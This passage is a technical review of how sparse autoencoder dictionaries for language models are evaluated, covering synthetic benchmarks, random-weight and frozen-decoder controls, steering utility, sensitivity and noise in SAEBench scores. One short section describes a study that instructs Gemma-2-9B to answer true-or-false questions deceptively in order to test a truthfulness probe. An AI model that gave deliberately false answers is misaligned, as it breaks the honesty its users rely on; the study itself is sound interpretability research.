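Even Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The activations contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to isolate it. Every feature here is a direction by construction, so the failure can't be explained by language models not representing concepts as directions, as defenders of dictionaries sometimes explain poor results.

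Some changes that improved reconstruction made recovery worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. They link this to the mixing of correlated features described earlier.

Matching pursuit gave the clearest case of a design explaining more variance while its recovery of the true features got worse. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, increased the overlap between them. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more variance, while the other designs explained less.

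The formula above suggests why. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, the share that random directions can explain rises from about 12% in 1,536 dimensions to about 44% in 256. Matching pursuit can easily exploit this, because any latent it picks may fit only by accident. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can overfit in this way, and that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat. One clear advantage of matching pursuit is that none of its latents went dead in any of their tests.

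Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
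| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present these figures as confirmation that a single dictionary can have high explained variance and low recovery, which is correct. But the table also supports using the frontier to rank designs. At an L0 of 20, explained variance and recovery put the four designs in the same order. At 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied on both measures.

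The two studies disagree about Matryoshka, which came last in this table and first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. The studies used different recovery measures and training recipes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adapted Matryoshka's training to revive dead latents, a problem they found was worst for Matryoshka at low L0. Their data may also suit Matryoshka unusually well, because its first level has 128 latents, the same as the number of family trees in the data. Matryoshka had no such lead in the board-game tests described earlier.

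No artificial benchmark can establish how well dictionaries work on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate. They treat the benchmark as a minimum standard because a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed when they hold only roughly.

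### Dictionaries for random transformers

In an early test on real networks, Karvonen, Wright and others (2024) trained dictionaries on chess models. The dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from one with random weights, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Heap and colleagues tried the same control on language models and found a much smaller difference.

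They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of each model:

- The model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one variant, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token).
- The model as it was before any training.
- The trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

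They then sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored each with a version of the automated interpretability test in which the judge decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in a passage. For the largest model, the scores for the random-weight and untrained versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar. Loss recovered couldn't be compared, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without a dictionary.

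The overlap was weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low. Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model also found that interpretability scores could be used to distinguish trained weights from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why a random network should have interpretable latents at all. Suppose a text's tokens give a sparse list of concepts z, and the embeddings combine them as x = Dz. A layer with random weights W then outputs

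$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list still determines the activations, so a dictionary can recover a latent for a word such as "the" from a network that has learned nothing. This also fits the near-chance result for fresh random vectors, which destroy the link between a word and its activation.

Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, similarly point out that latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe. One commenter notes that all three example latents shown for the random models were of this kind. The thread also quotes Anthropic's description of a 2023 control experiment, in which a dictionary for random weights contained many single-token latents and others that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

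A measurement by Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy therefore showed a difference between trained and random models that the average interpretability score did not.

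The control undermines the inference that a dictionary with a high average interpretability score has found learned, abstract features. It doesn't show that the dictionaries found the wrong features. A random network's activations do carry the identity of each token, so a latent for "the" may be correct for that network. The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its later title faults the metrics.

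Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, ran a similar control with a task attached. They trained Matryoshka dictionaries on about 910,000 CT and MRI images, using embeddings from two trained vision models and from a random-weight copy of one of them, BiomedParse. They then tested how well the latents could identify anatomy:

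| Model | Explained variance of the dictionaries | Anatomy classification (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, trained | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 at best (0.907 without a dictionary) |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 at best (0.912 without a dictionary) |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 |

Some dictionaries for the random model reconstructed better than any for DINOv3 but were far worse at the task. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is an insufficient proxy for semantic usefulness. That is true when comparing models. The result is weaker evidence about choosing between dictionaries for one model, because a random network probably has little information about anatomy for any dictionary to find.

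Their measure of whether a latent stands for one thing also distinguishes the models less clearly than they suggest. Scores ranged from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random model and from 0.036 to 0.394 for trained BiomedParse, so some dictionaries for the trained model scored no higher than those for the random one. DINOv3 scored higher overall than both, at 0.356 to 0.714.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

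Random models test whether the scores depend on what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept real activations, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and restricted what the dictionary could learn. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three frozen baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains as usual.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
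- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains as usual.

Their headline is that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. These figures don't all belong to the same baseline. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, which also came closest on interpretability. The following scores are for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

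| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained dictionary in every comparison. The soft-frozen baseline was much worse at probing. The frozen decoder's editing score was close to that of an edit with no effect, about 0.5. With JumpReLU, the fully frozen versions explained 0.58 to 0.61 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained dictionary.

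Most of that 0.58 can be reached without finding any features. In Gemma-2-2B, the chance formula gives 0.41 for 160 active latents out of 73,728 random directions, and Korznikov and colleagues' plain random decoder scored 0.43. In Llama-3-8B, the formula gives 0.30 and the random decoder scored 0.27. The higher figures come from random directions drawn to match the overall spread of real activations, so that baseline starts with some information about the model.

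### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

The strongest results come from the soft-frozen decoder, and its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction at the limit of its allowed movement has the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so u can point almost exactly at any target. Training can therefore give any latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 untouched random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

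Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen dictionary must get its scores by combining nearly random directions efficiently. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly, and groups of latents can come closer than single ones because their random parts partly cancel. If four latents each have a similarity of 0.6 with the same feature, their sum has a similarity of about 0.83. This may be why the soft-frozen dictionary did so well on editing, where RAVEL can swap many latents at once.

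They also tightened the limit, which gives a direct test of how much the remaining freedom matters. The table adds the fully trained and fully frozen dictionaries at either end, along with the highest similarity a latent can reach with a target at right angles to its starting direction:

| Required similarity to the start | Highest similarity with a target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
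|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing results stay fairly stable from 0.80 to 0.95 while explained variance falls. Editing worked nearly as well as with full training when directions could move a little, but most of the benefit disappeared in the last row, where they couldn't move at all. Editing therefore depends on learned directions, although it seems to need only rough ones.

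Probing scores barely depend on the decoder directions, since the frozen decoder did better than the soft-frozen ones. A probe uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, and the encoder was trained freely in every row. Automated interpretability also depends on the encoder, because it tests where a latent fires. A decoder baseline therefore can't show that these scores are insensitive to learning, because the encoder they measure was trained.

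The frozen encoder is the fairer control for interpretability, and it did much worse than the soft-frozen decoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Half of the test passages were positive, so guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues still found some frozen-encoder latents with sensible descriptions, which shows that a few readable examples are weak evidence that a dictionary is good.

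### Whether the gaps are real

Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary three times and tested whether the fully trained version scored higher than frozen variants. They made 30 comparisons for each score, covering two designs, three model layers and five frozen variants. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. The other 19 probing and editing comparisons don't show that the dictionaries performed equally, because three runs are too few to detect small differences.

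In two of the three layers, editing couldn't have separated the trained dictionaries from the frozen ones. The trained BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.512 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.533 in Llama-3-8B, barely better than an edit that does nothing. The frozen ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Because editing failed with both, their similar scores are weak evidence about how they compare when editing works.

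The critics' case is strongest for one-latent probing, where the trained dictionary scored 0.721 and one with a frozen decoder scored 0.692. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary's size alone inflates this score, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The gaps are clearer with five latents. In layer 19, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.900 and the best frozen one scored 0.829, so the frozen one made about 70% more errors.

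Unexpectedly, explained variance, a proxy metric, was the only score in this comparison that separated trained from frozen dictionaries every time. This is partly because training targets reconstruction directly and the score hardly varies between runs. Still, explained variance would be the best single score for telling a trained dictionary from these baselines, provided the dictionaries had the same L0 and size.

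Explained variance is a poorer guide to whether training has finished. In one JumpReLU run, Korznikov and colleagues found that it had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. Its final value was 0.86. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when training data was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. This fits the earlier finding that loss recovered levels off long before the same latents start to reappear across runs.

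Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone with a new design train the three frozen baselines alongside it and report the gap on each score, with several seeds where possible. This advice is sensible, particularly if researchers include the fully frozen versions and don't compare only with the best baseline on each score.

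### Scores that fall for an untrained dictionary

Some scores do clearly separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for such scores in image models, using photographs that people had already labelled with attributes such as a bird's belly pattern. They compared trained dictionaries with an untrained one and with random activations. An existing measure of whether latents stand for one thing hardly changed between the three. Another did not separate them on bird photographs but did on everyday scenes. A third, which compares the arrangement of images before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained dictionary than for the trained ones.

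Their own test has two parts. For each labelled attribute, it first picks up to three latents that together fire on the same images as the label. It then uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly an image editor has changed from solid to striped, and checks whether the matched latents respond. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

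Each Δ is the average change in how often the matched latents fire, one for the attribute added and one for the attribute removed. Suppose that editing the images raises the firing rate of the "striped belly" latents from 10% to 70% and lowers that of the "solid belly" latents from 80% to 20%. The changes are 0.6 and −0.6, so the score is 1.2. Matching and the TAPAScore both fell sharply for the untrained dictionary and for random activations, with the TAPAScore falling almost to zero.

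The matching score was less reliable on its own. Larger untrained dictionaries matched the labels better because they had more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score before comparing sizes. Even after that correction, matching and the edit test sometimes disagreed. For TopK dictionaries on bird images, matching generally improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Some latents in the larger dictionaries probably matched an attribute because they responded to something else that tends to appear with it in the photographs.

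The edit test requires labelled concepts, so it can't show whether a dictionary found features that nobody has labelled. The largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, far fewer than most dictionaries for language models have. But the test checks whether a latent changes when its supposed concept changes and the rest of the input stays the same, which neither reconstruction nor a readable description requires.

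## Whether interpretable latents are more useful

Even if reconstruction and sparsity scores predicted which dictionaries people can read, those dictionaries might not be better for anything else. The automated interpretability score measures whether a description predicts where a latent fires. It doesn't measure how the model's behavior changes when someone steers by adding the latent's direction, or whether the latent fires on every relevant case, as a detector should. An auditor who only wants to read which latents were active on a suspicious answer doesn't need to know these things, but many of the uses that researchers propose for dictionaries involve more than reading latents.

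### A comparison of 90 dictionaries

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable dictionaries also steer better. They trained 90 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, covering five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six values of L0 from about 50 to 820, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored each dictionary's interpretability as in SAEBench, averaging over 100 random latents.

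They then steered with latents from the same sample and scored each output using *AxBench*'s combined score for concept, instruction and fluency. They used five instructions to choose among six steering strengths and five others to compute the final score.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank coefficient, which counts the pairs of dictionaries that both scores put in the same order:

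$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose three dictionaries rank A, B, C by interpretability and A, C, B by steering. Both rankings place A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Across all 90 dictionaries, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. The more interpretable dictionary of a pair therefore steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The agreement varied a lot between groups:

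| Group | Dictionaries | τ | Range if the scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 near 50 | 15 | 0.54 | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| L0 near 80 | 15 | 0.35 | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| L0 near 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| L0 near 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| L0 near 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| L0 near 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
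| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | −0.35 to 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues label the last column as confidence intervals, but the ranges come from shuffling the scores and centre on zero. Chance alone would produce values inside them 95% of the time, and they don't measure how precisely the study estimated each value. The negative values for Gated dictionaries and for an L0 near 520 lie well inside these ranges, so neither is good evidence that interpretability hurts steering. The 0.54 at an L0 near 50 is much better supported, with a p-value of 0.0034, or about 0.02 after correcting for tests at six levels of L0.

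L0 may explain part of the overall agreement, as it does for other pairs of scores. When Wang and colleagues compared dictionaries only within six groups of similar L0 and averaged the results, τ fell to 0.165, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. These groups still mix three models, and some agreement would arise if one model were easier both to steer and to describe. Interpretability seems to predict steering only weakly, though it may predict it better among very sparse dictionaries.

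### One description in both scores

The study also used the descriptions from the interpretability test as the concepts that the steering judge looked for, which could make the two scores agree. A latent with a bad description scores badly on interpretability and probably on steering too, even if it changes the model's output in a consistent way that the description doesn't mention. Some descriptions, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", would give a judge little to look for.

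Low steering scores could also hide a real relationship. They averaged only 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 for Qwen and 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale that goes up to 2. When most latents barely steer, noise can easily change the ranking of the dictionaries. The study can't show whether the shared descriptions or the noise had the larger effect.

### Selecting the latents that steer

Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents simply can't steer, so they looked for a way to pick the ones that can. Their measure is the change in token confidence. They give the model a neutral opening ("From my experience,"), amplify one latent tenfold and record how much the probability of the most likely next token changes:

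$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{after}} + \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is about −1.39. A large change in either direction marks the latent as a candidate. This criterion depends only on how much the latent affects the model's prediction, not on what the latent means.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
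| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score is an earlier selection method, explained in the next part. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over it, but the gains calculated from the averages in the table are about 41%, 37% and 13%. Their procedure also favours their own method. For each dictionary, they tried several sets of latents, from the top one in each direction to the top fifth, and kept the set that steered best. Some of these sets probably won by chance. The output score had to use sets of the same size, which may not have been the best size for it.

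They then report that the agreement between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, with a τ of −0.069 and an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. But this comparison uses each dictionary's percentage gain over its own earlier steering score, not its score after selection. Suppose selection takes an interpretable dictionary from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The interpretable dictionary steers better both before and after selection, but it ranks lower on gain, at 100% against 150%. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much a dictionary benefits from selection, but not that it stops predicting how well the selected latents steer.

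### Latents that detect and latents that act

A better explanation of the weak agreement is that detecting a concept and producing it are often jobs for different latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most if researchers passed it straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent after a neutral prompt and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce one of the 20:

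$$S_{\text{out}} = \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p\right]_{\text{before}}$$

Here p and r are the probability and rank of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. The "primary" latent could easily score higher on an interpretability test based on activating text, although the "hair" latent is the useful one for steering.

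Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, where output scores were near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Wang and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, both just before the halfway point. They therefore measured steering in layers where few latents steer well, and the relationship between interpretability and steering could be different in later layers.

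Interpretability and usefulness may be slightly negatively correlated in a later layer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied latents in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. It compared how well descriptions predicted where the latents fire with how well descriptions of their effects matched the text produced by steering. Latents that were harder to describe by their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects. One of them made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description.

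Arad and colleagues found that removing latents with low output scores doubled or tripled SAE steering scores on *AxBench*, bringing them close to those of supervised methods. That gain is measured against the original study's SAE scores. Unfiltered latents did better in Arad and colleagues' rerun, so filtering helped less, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas the supervised methods were scored on all of them.

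The gain may not carry over to other settings. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. They used these descriptions to pick latents for *AxBench* concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over the different numbers of concepts they kept, steering scores were 23.2% higher than without selection and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter, which implies that the filter did slightly worse than no selection.

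Liu and colleagues also measured how often a latent's input and output descriptions differ. Of 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 29.3% had the same meaning in both. Another 63.7% had different but related meanings, such as a latent that fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no clear connection. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Some related pairs are close, such as legal citations and "statutes", so input descriptions mislead for fewer than 70.7% of these latents. Still, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that standard descriptions fail to capture a latent's effect on the output, and that combining input and output descriptions works best.

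### What predicts steering instead

The arrangement of a dictionary's directions can predict how strongly a latent must be pushed to steer a model, without any description of the latent. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) took latents connected to refusing harmful requests and found the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many similar directions nearby tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation between this crowding and the size of the push was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The relationship disappeared in the deepest Gemma-2-2B layer tested. Their explanation is that adding one direction also partly adds its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour.

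This conflicts with Zhang and Wang's requirement that a good dictionary avoid near-duplicate latents. A more redundant dictionary might be easier to steer with but harder to use for tracing an output to its causes. But Khan and colleagues measured only the push needed for one behaviour and left side effects for later work, so latents that make steering easy may not make it precise.

A latent can also affect a model's output without giving people a consistent way to steer it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed each time. In ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the changes rarely lined up along one direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat orderly effects that usually spanned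 several directions. Latents for operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, had scattered effects, which makes sense because the effect of copying depends on the word copied. A description such as "copies a word from earlier in the text" could be accurate and still not help anyone predict what the model will write when they amplify the latent.

### Uses other than steering

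The latents that align best with a concept may not be the ones that most affect a model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations. They ranked latents by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both lists, though this is more than the two or so expected by chance.

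Removing latents that appear on both lists changed 12.2% of answers on held-out questions, modestly more than the 8.5% changed by removing the same number of latents that only the probe relied on. Removing random latents changed 1%. In a separate set of 800 questions, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the removal pushed the model towards answering "False" rather than making it more honest.

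*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a larger gap in a robot-control model. Removing a latent chosen because it matched a concept left the robot's success rate at 93%, while removing one chosen because it tracked the robot's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

Zhang and Wang's comparison of SAEBench scores is the closest counterpart to Wang and colleagues' ranking for other uses. Interpretability was moderately related to unlearning scores, but RAVEL and TPP scores were related to loss recovered instead. This is weak evidence because the comparison did not hold L0 fixed.

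### Whether a latent fires on every case

What matters most for detection is sensitivity, the chance that a latent fires on a text its description covers. A latent described as "harmful requests" could fire only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. The automated interpretability test rarely catches this, just as it can miss that an "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds.

One way to check is to have a language model write new text from the description and see whether the latent fires. *FADE* (2025) includes such a test, called clarity, among four separate measures of a description. But if the latent stays silent, the fault may lie with the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this by leaving the description out:

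1. They collected 15 passages on which a latent fires.
2. A language model saw the passages and wrote ten new ones with the same kind of content.
3. The sensitivity score was the share of the new passages on which the latent fired.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These failures don't seem to come from badly written passages. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

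The figure of about 6% of readable latents is small, but it probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. These filters removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries with a million latents and 51% in dictionaries with 65,000.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka, which was meant to prevent such problems in larger dictionaries. Matryoshka has low absorption on first letters, but absorption is only one cause of low sensitivity, and the others evidently remained. At a fixed size, dictionaries with a higher L0 were more sensitive, whereas automated interpretability is often better at low L0.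 Someone who chooses a large, very sparse dictionary because its latents are easy to describe may therefore get latents that fail to activate on more of the cases their descriptions cover.

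## Whether the downstream scores can be trusted

Much of the evidence against the frontier comes from SAEBench's downstream scores, so it is only as reliable as those scores. In May 2026 Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests: default sparse probing, the larger probing test sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. He left out absorption, which measures one particular fault rather than overall quality, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

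### Scoring one dictionary five times

Every downstream test has some randomness, for example in which texts it samples or which latents the judge sees. To measure the effect of this randomness, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents, with a different random seed each time, so any change in a score was noise.

The noise determines how large a gap between two dictionaries has to be before a single run of each can support a conclusion. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, the smallest reliable difference is

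$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average | Noise (s as a share of the average) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
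| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Default probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

With 50 latents removed, another dictionary would need nearly double this one's TPP score to count as better. With 10 removed, the minimum difference needed (0.039) is larger than the average score (0.025). TPP is less noisy on some other dictionaries. With 50 latents removed, its noise was 7.3% on a GPT-2 small dictionary and 5.7% on a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary.

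RAVEL's disentanglement score is the mean of its cause and isolation scores, each of which is more than ten times as noisy as the mean. The errors in the two scores must therefore nearly cancel, so a run that changes the intended attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more. A gain in the cause score alone is weak evidence of a better dictionary.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. For S runs of each dictionary it is t·s·√(2/S), with a smaller t as S grows, which gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from his formula.)

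These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring. Comparing two designs also involves noise from training, because each training run gives a different dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained each of its dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with five seeds. In one configuration, RAVEL disentanglement had a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs, compared with 0.001 when Chanin scored one dictionary repeatedly. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries aren't the same kind. But if 0.009 is typical, the RAVEL threshold for comparing two single training runs would be about 0.035 instead of 0.004.

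### Scoring dictionaries as they train

To test whether the scores differ reliably between dictionaries, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, each at an L0 of 50 and of 100, on 1.5 billion tokens. He saved 28 checkpoints of each dictionary and ran every test on them. He then divided the spread between the four dictionaries' average scores by how much each score fluctuated between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the differences between dictionaries are no larger than the fluctuations.

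Reconstruction error had a ratio of 14.2, and the spliced-in loss had a ratio of 8.4. Among the downstream scores, sae-probes had the highest ratio, at 5.4 to 6.6, followed by default one-latent probing at 4.2, RAVEL disentanglement at 2.6 and automated interpretability at 1.8. Some of reconstruction error's advantage comes from the choice of dictionaries, because two of them had twice as many active latents as the others, which directly lowers the error.

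SCR had a ratio of 3.5 to 3.9 when it removed 20 latents or fewer, which is better than RAVEL or automated interpretability. But Chanin objects to both SCR and TPP because they can fall as training goes on. He takes this as a clear sign of a bad score, because it implies that training makes dictionaries worse. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training for all four dictionaries. TPP fell at every setting from 50 latents up but rose at 10 or fewer. SCR fell even at its standard setting of 10 latents for the two BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

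A downstream score that falls during training could still correctly measure how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts. Critics of the training objective argue that it makes some latents worse by rewarding absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries trained on at most a tenth of the usual data often had less absorption than those trained on all 500 million tokens. In the same paper, though, TPP hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and SCR rose and fell without a clear trend. The decline is therefore a reason to suspect the scores, but testing that suspicion requires data with known features.

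Designers usually compare dictionaries that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in how many nested levels each training step used, from one to four, and trained each version with three seeds. For every score, he split the variance into a part due to the version, a part due to the training seed and a part due to the checkpoint:

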